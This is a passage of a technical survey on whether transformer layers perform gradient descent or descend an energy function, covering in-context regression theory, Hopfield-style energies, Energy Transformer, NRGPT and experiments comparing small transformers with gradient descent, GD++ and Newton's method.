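| 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.03 |
| 4 (inputs doubled) | −3 | −243 |

Within the range, extra passes repair a poor preconditioner. Outside it they make matters worse.

### Training on the steps themselves

Huang and colleagues also let a single linear attention layer append its estimate of the task's weights to the sequence as a new token, then use the longer sequence to produce a better estimate. They prove that a layer trained by gradient flow learns to take repeated gradient steps, and that about $\log d$ steps recover the task's weights almost exactly. However, the training sequences contained the successive estimates of gradient descent, so the layer could learn the algorithm by copying them. The layer's own weights also started in a special form, and one of them stayed fixed at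 $-1$.

Zhang and Cao likewise trained a single softmax layer to reproduce one step of plain gradient descent on a classification loss, and then looped it. The layer converged to normalized gradient descent, the step that softmax attention can compute exactly. These two results show that a layer can learn a gradient step from examples of gradient steps, but not that it would learn one if trained on the final prediction.

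### Sequences instead of labelled pairs

Language models predict the next token at every position, so their training loss differs from the error on one query. *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* (Sander, Giryes and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple version of this task. Each sequence follows the rule $s_{t+1} = Ws_t$, with a new matrix $W$ for every sequence, and the network has to predict the next vector. The paper assumes that all the possible matrices commute and preserve vector length. In suitable coordinates, each entry of $s_t$ is therefore a complex number that turns by a fixed angle at every step.

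The tokens have the form $(0, s_t, s_{t-1})$: an empty space for the prediction, the current vector and the previous one. Each token thus contains an input to $W$ and the corresponding output. For one layer of linear attention whose weight blocks are multiples of the identity, Sander and colleagues prove that the training loss is smallest when the layer estimates $W$ by one gradient step from zero on

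$$\frac12\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\|s_{t+1} - Ws_t\|^2.$$

For long sequences, the step size is about $3/(2T_{\max})$, where $T_{\max}$ is the longest sequence length in training. The curvature of this loss grows with the sequence length $T$, so the ideal step size is roughly $1/T$, but the layer uses one stored step size for every length. Its step is therefore about 50% too large at $T_{\max}$, about right at two thirds of that length, and too small for shorter sequences.

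Sander and colleagues object that the earlier regression theorems assume paired tokens without any guarantee that a transformer would form them. Their own theorem also assumes paired tokens. They prove that a softmax layer with two heads can approximately build these tokens, but not that training makes it do so. When each token holds only $s_t$, they describe the minimum in terms of attention heads that split the computation and a learned positional encoding, rather than as a gradient step.

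### Softmax attention and mismatched tasks

Ahn and colleagues took a first step beyond linear attention by proving that, in one layer of ReLU attention, isotropic data lead to weights of the same form but with a different constant. More recently, *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) shows that the outputs, gradients and training path of a softmax layer approach those of a normalized linear layer as prompts grow longer. In the experiments, linear attention always had the lower error, but the gap shrank as prompts grew longer.

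Softmax and linear attention agree here because of a special property of Gaussian inputs. If a head weights each example by $e^{q^\top x_i}$, the weighted average of infinitely many Gaussian inputs is exactly $\Sigma q$, which is linear in the query $q$. With one-dimensional inputs of $+1$ or $-1$, the average is $\tanh(q)$, which levels off. The agreement therefore doesn't show how softmax attention treats the very different vectors inside a language model.

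*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) analyses the training of several softmax heads, but only in one layer. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) lists only two analyses of training with more than one softmax layer. Both concern sequences generated by discrete causal graphs and train the layers one at a time. Joint training matters for interpreting layers as optimization steps, because later layers must continue from whatever estimate the earlier layers learn to produce.

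*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of infinitely many training prompts. It derives the exact error, in the high-dimensional limit, of a simplified linear attention layer trained on a finite set of prompts. The covariance of the true weights may differ between training and test. One term in the error measures this mismatch, and the same measure also predicted the performance of nonlinear transformers. Training on a wider range of tasks can raise the error if those tasks are poorly aligned with the test tasks, and even training on exactly the test distribution of tasks isn't always best. The analysis assumes isotropic inputs, so it doesn't cover the change in input covariance that makes a learned preconditioner wrong.

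## Energy functions whose descent steps resemble transformer layers

In the hand-built weights and theorems above, the layers update a small predictor. Under the energy interpretation, each layer should instead lower an energy, a single number computed from the token vectors. Several groups have tried to define an energy whose gradient gives attention and the feed-forward network. This works exactly for one token attending to a fixed context, provided the weights satisfy certain restrictions. Extending it to a full block, which updates all the tokens at once, requires further changes that ordinary transformers don't have.

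### The modern Hopfield network

A Hopfield network is a model of associative memory. It stores a set of patterns and, starting from a damaged or partial one, moves downhill on an energy until it reaches a stored pattern. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, found an energy for which the downhill step is softmax attention. With stored patterns $k_1, \dots, k_N$ and current state $x$, it is, up to a constant,

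$$E(x) = -\frac1\beta \log \sum_{j=1}^N e^{\beta k_j^\top x} + \frac12\|x\|^2.$$

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smooth version of the maximum, so the first term is low when $x$ lines up with at least one pattern. A larger $\beta$ brings it closer to the true maximum. The second term stops $x$ from growing without limit. Differentiating the logarithm produces softmax weights:

$$\nabla E(x) = x - \sum_j \alpha_j k_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{\beta k_j^\top x}}{\sum_m e^{\beta k_m^\top x}}.$$

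In a gradient step of size 1 the two copies of $x$ cancel, which leaves

$$x \leftarrow x - \nabla E(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j k_j.$$

The new state is a weighted average of the patterns, with most weight on those that resemble the old state. This is attention with the keys also serving as values.

The step cannot raise the energy, for much the same reason that an ISTA step cannot raise its objective. The first term is concave, so it never lies above its tangent. Replacing it with its tangent at the current state gives an upper bound on $E$, and the weighted average exactly minimizes that bound. Ramsauer and colleagues derive the update this way, while *Entropy Rectifying Guidance for Diffusion and Flow Models* (2025) equivalently describes it as a gradient descent step. If a pattern is well separated from the others, a single step from nearby almost recovers it. If several patterns lie close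 together, the state moves toward their average instead.

A transformer layer adds the weighted average to the token instead of replacing the token with it. This is also a gradient step of size 1, but only on the first term of the energy. Because that term is concave, a step of any length lowers it, but it has no minimum, so the steps never converge. For example, with the patterns $+1$ and $-1$ and $\beta = 2$, the weighted average is $\tanh(2x)$. Starting at 0.5, the Hopfield update gives 0.76, 0.91 and 0.95 and settles at 0.96. The version with a residual connection gives 1.26, 2.25 and 3.25 and keeps growing by about 1 per layer.

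A Hopfield network also keeps its patterns fixed while the state changes, whereas a transformer updates every token, and each token serves as a pattern for others. The energy has no value matrix. Ramsauer and colleagues add one by multiplying the weighted average of the patterns by another matrix after the step, but the product is not the next state of the descent, so the theorem that the energy falls doesn't apply to it.

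### When an update is a gradient

There is a simple test for whether a layer's correction $\Delta(x)$ can be a plain gradient step. If $\Delta = -\nabla E$, then

$$\frac{\partial \Delta_a}{\partial x_b} = -\frac{\partial^2 E}{\partial x_b\,\partial x_a} = \frac{\partial \Delta_b}{\partial x_a},$$

because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. The matrix of these derivatives, the Jacobian, must be symmetric at every point. Conversely, every smooth correction with a symmetric Jacobian everywhere is the downhill gradient of some energy.

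A layer that rotates a vector by a quarter turn, from $(a, b)$ to $(-b, a)$, fails the symmetry condition. It adds the correction $(-a-b,\; a-b)$, whose first entry has derivative $-1$ with respect to $b$ and whose second has derivative $+1$ with respect to $a$. A gradient step requires these to be equal. Four such layers return the vector to where it started, so no fixed energy can fall at every step. If the layer also shrinks the vector, it still fails the condition, although $\|x\|^2$ then falls at every step. Such a layer descends only in the looser sense that allows a preconditioner, which excludes very little. The strict claim is more informative because it requires symmetry.

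For the feed-forward network, the condition ties the second matrix to the first. When the input crosses the point at which one ReLU unit switches on, the Jacobian changes by the outer product of that unit's output weights and its input weights. This product is symmetric only if the two weight vectors are parallel. Unless several units switch at the same place, then, $W_2$ has to equal $W_1^\top$ up to a rescaling of each unit. With $W_2 = W_1^\top$ and no output bias, the energy is

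$$E(x) = -\tfrac12\big\|\max(0,\, W_1x + b_1)\big\|^2.$$

Attention faces a similar restriction. Let $W_O$ be the matrix that maps a head's output back into the residual stream, and suppose that a token $x$ attends to two fixed context tokens $h_1$ and $h_2$. The Jacobian of the head's output is a positive number times

$$W_OW_V(h_1 - h_2)\,\big[W_Q^\top W_K(h_1 - h_2)\big]^\top.$$

For this to be symmetric in every context, $W_OW_V$ must be a multiple of $W_Q^\top W_K$ (leaving aside matrices of rank one), so the value matrix can no longer be chosen independently. The head can only move a token towards the content that raised its attention scores or, if the multiple is negative, away from it.

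Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, reach the same restriction from the other direction. They start from the energy

$$E(x_i) = -\tau \sum_{\text{heads}} \log \sum_{j \le i} \exp\!\Big(\tfrac1\tau\, x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K h_j\Big)$$

and take one gradient step of size 1 from $x_i = h_i$. With $\tau = \sqrt{d_k}$, the result is standard multi-head attention, residual connection and softmax included, except that $W_V = W_K$ and $W_O = W_Q^\top$. Half of the attention parameters disappear.

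The weights that von Oswald and colleagues constructed for in-context regression don't satisfy the condition. Their layer uses a token's input to update its target but never changes the input, so the Jacobian isn't symmetric. A layer can therefore take an exact gradient step for an implicit linear model without descending any energy over its token vectors. The update does descend an energy if one holds the inputs fixed, starts the implicit model at zero and considers only the targets of the example tokens. The layer then takes a gradient step of size $\eta$ on $\frac{1}{2N}\big\|\sum_i y_ix_i\big\|^2$, which reaches zero when the remaining errors are uncorrelated with the inputs. Including the query makes the Jacobian asymmetric again, because the query's update depends on the examples but their updates don't depend on the query.

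### Tokens that also serve as keys

Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Transformer*, began with an energy for all the tokens together and accepted whatever block its gradient produced. Let $g_A$ be the layer-normalized version of token $x_A$, with key $k_A = W_Kg_A$ and query $q_A = W_Qg_A$. For one head, the energy is

$$E = -\frac1\beta \sum_C \log \sum_{B \ne C} e^{\beta k_B^\top q_C} \;-\; \sum_B\sum_\mu G(m_\mu^\top g_B).$$

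The first part is low when every token's query matches the keys of some other tokens. The second part compares each token with a set of learned vectors $m_\mu$, which act as memories. If $G$ is the integral of an activation function, the gradient of the second part is a feed-forward network whose second matrix is the transpose of its first. Hoover and colleagues built the model to fill in hidden patches of images. In this task, the first part passes information between patches, and the second is lower for patches that look like parts of real pictures.

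In the attention part, each token appears both as a query and as a key, so its gradient has two terms:

$$-\frac{\partial E_{\text{att}}}{\partial g_A} = \sum_{C\ne A} \alpha_{AC}\,W_Q^\top k_C + \sum_{C\ne A} \alpha_{CA}\,W_K^\top q_C,$$

where $\alpha_{AC}$ is the weight that token $A$ gives to token $C$. The first term is ordinary attention with tied values. The second pulls a token towards the queries of the tokens that attend to it, and standard attention has nothing like it.

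Leaving the second term out can make the energy rise. Suppose there are two tokens, both at $(1, 1)$, that attend only to each other. Ignore normalization, and let

$$W_K^\top W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ -2 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both attention scores are 0 at the start, so the energy is 0. The first term alone moves each token in the direction $(-1, 1)$. After a step of size 0.1, the tokens are at $(0.9, 1.1)$, both scores are $-0.4$, and the energy has risen to 0.8. Descending the full gradient moves each token in the direction $(2, -2)$. A step of the same size then takes the tokens to $(1.2, 0.8)$ and lowers the energy to $-1.6$.

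If one token's partner had stayed at $(1, 1)$, that token's score would have risen from 0 to 0.2, as expected from the gradient. But both tokens moved at once, each improving its score against the other's old position, and both scores fell.

Hoover and colleagues keep the extra term, so their update differs from standard attention. Xu and colleagues avoid the term by letting only $x_i$ vary in their energy and fixing the context vectors $h_j$, including a copy of the token's own old value, as they were at the start of the layer. The attention step is then an exact gradient of that energy, but only for one layer. By the next layer the context vectors have changed, so the token's energy function is different even if the weights are the same.

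They treat gated feed-forward networks, used in Llama models, in the same way. These networks compute $W_d\big((W_gh) \odot \sigma(W_uh)\big)$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Freezing the gate $W_gh$ gives the energy $-(W_gh)^\top\phi(W_ux)$ with $\phi' = \sigma$, and one gradient step from $x = h$ gives the network's update with $W_d = W_u^\top$. If the gate varied with $x$, the gradient would contain another term.

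Freezing is convenient, but it can make the claim that a layer descends an energy trivial. For any correction $\Delta(h)$, the function $E(x) = -\Delta(h)^\top x$ with $h$ frozen has exactly $\Delta(h)$ as its negative gradient. Xu and colleagues freeze much less than that, and their energies do restrict the weights. Still, an energy is informative only to the extent that it still describes the token after the token has moved.

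An identity in *Tree Attention* shows the same difficulty in another form. Shyam, Pilault and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Attention*, write attention with completely free values as a gradient:

$$\sum_a \alpha_a v_a = \frac{\partial}{\partial \zeta}\log\sum_a e^{q^\top k_a + \zeta^\top v_a}\Big|_{\zeta = 0}.$$

The identity is exact, and using it makes attention faster to compute across many processors. But $\zeta$ is an auxiliary variable that stays at zero, and no layer updates it, so the identity doesn't mean that a stack of layers performs descent on the energy.

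### Symmetric weights and gradient flows

The extra term also disappears as a separate object if the weights are symmetric. Mathematicians who study idealized attention use the energy

$$\mathcal{E} = \sum_{i,j} e^{x_i^\top D x_j}$$

with a symmetric matrix $D$ in place of $W_Q^\top W_K$. A token's contribution as a key then equals its contribution as a query, so the gradient for token $i$ is twice $\sum_j e^{x_i^\top Dx_j}Dx_j$. Dividing this sum by the positive number $\sum_j e^{x_i^\top Dx_j}$ turns it into softmax attention with value matrix $D$. The softmax denominator becomes a step size that differs from token to token, and changing the lengths of the steps doesn't affect whether they go uphill or downhill.

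Burger, Kabri and colleagues (2025) made this argument rigorous in *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures*. They confine the tokens to the unit sphere to represent layer normalization, and replace the layers with continuous motion under the same matrices throughout. The energy rises steadily if the value matrix $V$ equals $D$ and falls if $V = -D$. Over time, the tokens approach stationary arrangements, at least along a subsequence of times.

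Many of the arrangements that maximize or minimize the energy are degenerate. When the eigenvalue of $D$ with the largest absolute value is positive, the energy is highest with all the tokens at a single point. When $D$ has a negative eigenvalue, the energy is also lowest with all of them at a single point. Burger and colleagues conjecture that the minimum spreads the tokens over the whole sphere, but only for the case where every eigenvalue is positive. A network that ran pure attention of this kind to convergence would often erase the differences between its tokens, so a useful model has to stop early or rely on its other parts.

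Burger and colleagues note that learned weights need not be symmetric and that their analysis does not cover masked attention. Zimin and colleagues cover ordinary transformer blocks by dropping the restrictions that would make those blocks gradient steps. They allow arbitrary query, key and value matrices, and in the feed-forward network, $W\sigma(Ax + b)$, they allow any $W$, whereas a gradient computed by the chain rule would have $A^\top$ in its place.

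### Energies that include the feed-forward step

Yang, Huang and Wipf (2022), in *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective*, set out to find an energy for attention and the feed-forward network together. Their attention energy depends on distances between tokens:

$$E_1 = -\sum_{i,j} e^{-\frac12\|y_i - y_j\|^2} + \frac12\sum_i\|y_i\|^2.$$

Expanding the squared distance gives $e^{y_i^\top y_j}$ times a factor for the length of each token. If layer normalization makes all the lengths equal, those factors cancel in the softmax. Yang and colleagues bound the energy from above by a convex function, take a gradient step of a particular size on the bound, and obtain

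$$y_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j e^{y_i^\top y_j}\,y_j}{\sum_j e^{y_i^\top y_j}}.$$

They prove that this update never raises $E_1$, even though all the tokens move at once. Other step sizes keep part of the old token, which produces a residual connection.

To add learned weights, they substitute $y_i = W^\top z_i$ with an invertible $W$. The attention scores become $z_i^\top WW^\top z_j$, so the query-key matrix is symmetric. $W$ cancels from the values, which leaves no value matrix to learn. This is consistent with the rule that ties values to queries and keys, because a gradient step in $y$ is equivalent to a step in $z$ preconditioned by $(WW^\top)^{-1}$.

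The feed-forward part is simpler than in a real transformer. A second energy, quadratic in each token, contributes a symmetric linear map. The ReLU comes from a penalty that is infinite for any vector with a negative entry, since replacing negative entries with zeros gives the nearest permitted vector. In a standard feed-forward network, the ReLU acts on hidden units and a second matrix multiplies the result, so the residual stream can contain negative numbers. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* describes the complete block as a symmetric transformer with shared weights, whose two parts together give an inexact gradient step.

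The step is inexact because the attention and feed-forward updates alternate. A step that lowers one energy can raise the other, and near the minimum of their sum this can raise the sum too. Suppose the attention energy is $\frac12(y-1)^2$ and the feed-forward energy is $\frac12(y+1)^2$, so their sum is lowest at $y = 0$. With steps of size 0.5, a block that starts at 3 ends at 0.5, and the sum falls from 10 to 1.25. A block that starts at the minimum ends at $-0.25$ and raises the sum. In the long run, the state alternates between $\frac13$ after attention and $-\frac13$ after the feed-forward step. With steps of size 0.1, it would stay within about 0.05 of the minimum.

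Yang and colleagues prove the general version: alternating steps lower the combined energy as long as the state is outside a region around the minimum, and smaller steps make this region smaller. The ReLU adds a condition that is hard to verify on real data, so they built 12-layer models of this restricted kind for two sets of reviews labelled by sentiment and computed the energy after each layer for 200 test texts. On average, the energy fell at every layer, both with random weights and after training. For the trained models, they changed the energy slightly to keep tokens close to their inputs. The results suggest that the theorem's conditions hold in practice. They are not evidence that training produces descent, since the energy also fell with random weights, and the experiment didn't test transformers with ordinary weights.

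Energy Transformer computes attention and the feed-forward part from the same input and adds both outputs at once, instead of alternating between them. Some ordinary language models, such as PaLM, also use this parallel layout.

### Causal masks and layer normalization

Under a causal mask, moving a token can change the corrections to later tokens but not to earlier ones. The Jacobian for the whole sequence therefore has nonzero entries on only one side of the diagonal, apart from the diagonal itself. An energy's gradient must have a symmetric Jacobian, so causal attention can't have an ordinary energy for the whole sequence unless the weights make the tokens ignore each other.

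Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *NRGPT*, respond by giving each token its own energy:

$$E_A = -\frac1\beta \sum_h a_h \log \sum_{B<A} e^{\beta g_B^\top J_h g_A} + E^{\text{FF}}_A, \qquad x_A \leftarrow x_A - \eta\,\frac{\partial E_A}{\partial g_A}.$$

Here $J_h$ is the query-key matrix of head $h$, $a_h$ is the learned weight for that head, and $\eta$ is a matrix that scales and mixes the step. Token $A$ also appears as a key in the energies of later tokens, but its update descends only its own energy, so the extra term from Energy Transformer is absent.

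The drawback is that a token's energy can rise when earlier tokens move. Dehmamy and colleagues argue for convergence from left to right. The first token depends on no others, so its energy falls until its normalized state stops changing. The second token's energy function is then fixed, so that token settles too, followed by the third, and so on. In their test with 30 iterations on nested arithmetic problems, energies fluctuated at first, later settled, and always ended lower than they began, which fits this account. In a language model with 6 or 12 iterations and a thousand tokens, however, most tokens may never reach the phase in which the guarantee applies.

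The matrix $\eta$ restores some of the freedom lost by tying the values. NRGPT replaces each head's free $W_OW_V$ with $a_h\eta J_h^\top$, and it can replace the free second feed-forward matrix with $\eta W_1^\top$. Without layer normalization, and once earlier tokens have settled, small steps lower the energy whenever the symmetric part of $\eta$ has no negative eigenvalues. The antisymmetric part is unrestricted because it only moves a token at right angles to the energy gradient.

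Layer normalization makes the condition much stricter. The gradient is taken with respect to the normalized vector $g$, but the step changes the unnormalized $x$. Hoover and colleagues handle this by using one gain for all the entries. Their normalization is then itself the gradient of a convex function, so its Jacobian $M$ is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, and in continuous time

$$\frac{dE}{dt} \propto -\sum_A\Big(\frac{\partial E}{\partial g_A}\Big)^{\!\top} M_A\, \frac{\partial E}{\partial g_A} \le 0.$$

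Standard layer normalization has a separate gain for each entry, $\gamma$, which makes its Jacobian asymmetric. The Jacobian also removes movement along the token's own direction, which differs from token to token. Dehmamy and colleagues find that, up to scale, only one fixed matrix guarantees descent for every token, $\eta = c\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$ with $c > 0$. This choice cancels the asymmetry but removes nearly all the freedom that $\eta$ was meant to provide.

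In practice they usually learn $\eta$ during training, which voids the guarantee. Dotlačil and Takmaz (2026), in *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty*, examined a trained NRGPT with six iterations and a learned $\eta$. The energy often fell from one iteration to the next, even without the guarantee. On their test sentences it levelled off by the fifth iteration and then changed sharply at the sixth, unlike an optimizer converging to a minimum. The training loss depended only on the prediction made after the last iteration, much as it did for the unrolled networks that reached their answer in a final jump.

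Dotlačil and Takmaz also show that, for one head with $\beta = 1$, the attention energy equals minus the average attention score minus the entropy of the attention weights. The entropy measures how widely the attention spreads, so low energy can mean either a good match between query and keys or merely diffuse attention. For example, if every score is zero, the energy is 0 for a token with one predecessor and about $-6.9$ for a token with 1,000 predecessors, although the query matches no key in either case.

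One version of NRGPT uses two separate feed-forward matrices, with the energy $-g^\top W_2\,\sigma(W_1g)$. Its negative gradient is the ordinary feed-forward output $W_2\,\sigma(W_1g)$ plus a second term, $W_1^\top\big(\sigma'(W_1g)\odot W_2^\top g\big)$. As with attention, leaving the weights untied adds a term that the standard block lacks. For ReLU units with $W_2 = W_1^\top$, the two terms are identical, so the second only doubles the step.

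### Separate weights and rotating positions

Energy Transformer and NRGPT apply one block repeatedly, so their energies stay the same from step to step. An ordinary transformer has different weights in each layer. Even if every layer satisfied all the restrictions above, each would descend a different energy, and their combined update could be one that no single energy allows. For example, a gradient step of size 1 on $\frac12(a-b)^2$ swaps the two entries of a vector, and one on $a^2$ flips the sign of the first entry. Together they make a quarter turn, which is not a gradient step on any single energy. The only remedy these papers offer for separate weights is to share them. Looped transformers come closer to having a fixed energy, but if the repeated block contains several different layers, the energy still changes within each pass.

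Rotary embeddings, which Llama and similar models use to encode position, cause a smaller problem. These rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. Xu and colleagues point out that the tied values would then have to depend on the positions of both tokens, which would take far more memory. They instead lower each attention score in proportion to the distance between the tokens. This adjustment doesn't depend on the tokens' contents, so it can be added inside the exponential without changing the form of the gradient.

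### Which parts of a standard block have an energy

| Part of the block | Relation to an energy |
|---|---|
| Softmax average over a fixed context, keys used as values | Exact gradient |
| Adding the average to the residual stream | Exact step of size 1, on an energy with no minimum |
| Layer normalization with a single gain | Compatible with descent in continuous time |
| Layer normalization with a gain per entry | Needs a matching step matrix |
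| Value and output matrices | Only if tied to the query and key matrices, up to a preconditioner |
| Feed-forward network | Only if the second matrix is the transpose of the first, up to a preconditioner |
| Attention among tokens that all move | Needs symmetric weights, an extra term or a frozen context |
| Attention followed by feed-forward | Approximate descent, away from the minimum |
| Causal mask | No energy for the sequence; one per token, which falls once earlier tokens settle |
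| Different weights in each layer | No common energy |

The rows of this table can't always be combined. For example, symmetric weights remove the extra attention term, but a causal mask breaks the symmetry again. A standard language model has a causal mask, free value matrices and separate weights in every layer, so none of these energies describes its whole forward pass.

Training could still push the unconstrained weight matrices towards satisfying these restrictions. The restrictions are equations between the matrices, such as $W_OW_V \propto W_Q^\top W_K$ for each head, so researchers can check them in any model with public weights. A close match would be evidence for the energy interpretation, because the standard architecture doesn't require it. A mismatch would rule out a plain gradient step on these energies, but not a step with an arbitrary preconditioner.

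## Small transformers trained on linear regression

The theorems about training do not cover deeper networks with free weights, so the evidence for these comes from experiments. In 2022 and 2023, three groups trained small transformers on regression prompts and compared them with known algorithms. Von Oswald and colleagues found that the transformers behaved like gradient descent or a faster variant of it. Akyürek and colleagues found that the best match depended on the size of the network, and Fu and colleagues found that the best match was close to Newton's method. Much of the disagreement arises because the groups trained different networks and compared them with different algorithms.

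### One layer against one gradient step

Von Oswald and colleagues gave each prompt 10 examples with 10-dimensional inputs. They drew the input entries uniformly between −1 and 1 and the true weights from a standard Gaussian, and added no noise. They trained a single layer of linear attention on fresh prompts at every step and compared it with one step of gradient descent from zero weights. They chose the learning rate for that gradient step by a search using 10,000 prompts.

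On 10,000 validation prompts, the layer and the gradient step made almost the same predictions. The derivatives of their predictions with respect to the query input also agreed almost perfectly in direction and length. The layer's prediction is linear in the query, so its derivative is its implicit weight vector. The agreement is informative because both predictors are poor. With so few examples, the best single step leaves about half the variance of the answers unexplained, so the layer and the gradient step must make nearly the same errors.

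The layer also matched gradient descent in its weights, as described earlier. Its error rose along with gradient descent's when the inputs covered a wider range, when the true weights were larger, and when the inputs came from Gaussian, exponential or Laplace distributions. Both improved steadily for 50 steps when applied repeatedly with damped updates. Because the weights matched, these results are more a check on the comparison than separate evidence.

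A single layer of softmax attention could not match the gradient step. For small scores $s$, the exponential $e^s$ is about $1 + s$. The $s$ term gives the products that gradient descent needs, but the 1 adds an average of all the values, regardless of the query. A second attention head can subtract that average. With some changes to the architecture, networks with softmax and layer normalization still resembled gradient descent, though less closely than linear networks did.

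Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a network with two attention layers on inputs and targets in separate tokens. The network matched one gradient step, but training took about ten times as long. Shortly before the error dropped, the first layer's output for each token began to depend strongly on the next token. This is consistent with the first layer copying each target into its input's token and the second layer taking the gradient step. Training succeeded only with softmax in the first layer.

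### Why deeper networks beat plain gradient descent

With more than one layer, the trained networks had lower errors than the same number of plain gradient steps. GD++ described them much better. In GD++, each layer takes a gradient step and also changes the inputs:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma S)\,x_j, \qquad S = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top.$$

Linear attention can do both at once, since the same sum over tokens can update the input part and the target part of each vector. In a direction where $S$ has eigenvalue $a$, the transformation multiplies the inputs by $1 - \gamma a$, so the eigenvalue becomes $a(1-\gamma a)^2$. If $\gamma = 1/(3a_{\max})$, the largest eigenvalue $a_{\max}$ falls to $4/9$ of its old value, while very small ones hardly change. If the eigenvalues start at 100 and 1 and $\gamma$ is reset this way at every layer, the condition number falls from 100 to about 45, 20, 9.3, 4.4,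 2.3, 1.4 and 1.07 over seven layers.

The next table shows how the error in the flat direction of this problem changes. Each gradient step uses the learning rate that removes the error in the steepest direction, and Iterative Newton starts from $\alpha = 1/10{,}000$.

| Layers or iterations | Gradient descent | GD++ | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 82% | 99.8% |
| 8 | 92% | 0.7% | 97% |
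| 9 | 91% | 0.002% | 95% |

Iterative Newton gets below 1% only at its 16th iteration, as in the earlier calculation.

The schedule in the table requires a different $\gamma$ and learning rate in each layer, because the inputs keep shrinking. A looped network uses the same two values on every pass, so its correction fades. That probably explains why ten passes through one trained layer gave worse results than five layers with separate weights.

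The looped networks also matched GD++ in their weights. In the two-pass network, averaging the trained weights with hand-built GD++ weights left the loss unchanged. With five separate layers, the network and GD++ again agreed almost perfectly in predictions and sensitivities, but averaging the weights raised the loss for most random seeds. The comparison may be at fault, since a change of scale in one layer can cancel a change in another and the correction for rescaling did not allow for that. Even so, the evidence that the five-layer network matches GD++ comes only from its outputs.

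The five-layer match also weakened on inputs far from the training range, and clipping may have made even this weaker match look better than it was. In networks with more than two layers, the experiments clipped all token values to between −10 and 10 after each step, for both the trained network and GD++. This stops both errors from growing, so the two error curves can level off together even if the underlying computations differ.

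A twelve-layer network with feed-forward parts and four heads per layer also behaved much like twelve steps of GD++. In another experiment, with targets taken from sine waves, a feed-forward network followed by one attention layer produced nearly the same curves as a similar network whose output layer took one explicit gradient step. Both results come from comparing outputs and sensitivities.

### How the best match changes with depth and noise

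Akyürek and colleagues used networks closer to language models, with softmax attention, a causal mask and separate tokens for inputs and targets. They searched over sizes and settled on 16 layers, 4 heads and vectors of length 512. They trained on prompts of 40 examples, mostly with 8-dimensional inputs, and compared the networks' predictions and implicit weights with those of several textbook methods.

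Without noise, the large network's predictions agreed closely with least squares, even on prompts with fewer than 8 examples. Many weight vectors fit such prompts exactly, and the network's predictions matched those of the shortest one. Nearest-neighbour methods, a single gradient step and one pass of online gradient descent all matched the network less closely. With noise, the best match was ridge regression, with a penalty that rose with the noise level exactly as the optimal predictor requires. These comparisons use only outputs, so they identify the function the network computes but not the algorithm it uses to compute it.

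Smaller networks are more revealing because they can't reach the optimum. One-layer networks came closer to a single gradient step than deeper networks did, but the fit was still poor. Networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. The prompts were all noiseless, so ridge regression was not the right answer for the networks with two to four layers.

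Akyürek and colleagues describe this as a series of transitions between algorithms, but it could also be one iterative algorithm stopped at different points. A few steps of gradient descent recover most of the weight in steep directions of the loss and little in flat ones, and a ridge penalty has roughly the same effect. The only version of full-batch gradient descent they tested as a candidate was a single step, so their comparison could not identify a model that runs five or ten steps.

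In a transformer trained on 4-dimensional problems, a probe with a small feed-forward network recovered $X^\top y$ well by about layer 7 and the least-squares weights by about layer 12. Linear probes did worse at both, even though the hand-built constructions store both linearly. The order fits gradient descent, Newton's method and the closed-form solution equally well, since all three need $X^\top y$ before they can produce weights. The nonlinear probe may have done some of the calculation itself, but probably not all of it, since it did worse on the control network.

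Vectors of length 16 were enough for the small networks to come close to ridge regression on 8-dimensional problems, and length 32 was enough on 16-dimensional problems. The construction for exact ridge regression stores a $d \times d$ matrix in each vector, which would take 64 entries in the first case and 256 in the second, so the networks must use a more compact method.

### Layers compared with Newton iterations

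Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer network in the style of GPT-2, with 8 heads per layer and 9.5 million parameters, on prompts of up to 40 examples in 20 dimensions. When they retrained a separate readout for each layer, predictions improved with depth. Retraining the readouts does not by itself produce this improvement, since in a ten-layer LSTM, an older kind of network that reads tokens one at a time, a retrained readout on the first layer predicted as well as the whole network.

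They measured similarity in two ways. Similarity of errors is the cosine between two methods' lists of prediction errors, with one error for each position in the prompt. For similarity of induced weights, they kept the examples fixed, fitted a weight vector to each method's predictions on many queries, and took the cosine between the two vectors. The next table shows how the best-matching Newton iteration changes with depth.

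| Layer | Best-matching Newton iteration | Similarity of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.98 |
| 8 | about 17 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 20 | 0.99 |

Each middle layer therefore advances by about three iterations, until both methods reach the least-squares solution. The number of gradient steps needed to match each layer grows much faster, from about 50 at layer 6 to roughly 200 at layer 7 and at least 400 at layer 8.

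The similarity scores alone would not have separated the two algorithms, since at layer 8 gradient descent scored 0.98 and Newton 0.99. Errors can be highly similar even when a layer has learned nothing. The first layer scored 0.95 against one gradient step, yet the cosine similarity between its induced weights and those of gradient descent was only 0.07. Two predictors that both output values close to zero make nearly the same errors, because each error is then almost equal to the target. The induced weights show that the network has no useful estimate until layer 3.

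Gradient descent needs hundreds of steps even though the inputs have equal variance in every direction. Much of the reason is probably that the measures average over all prompt lengths from 1 to 40, and $S$ is nearly singular when a prompt has about 20 examples in 20 dimensions.

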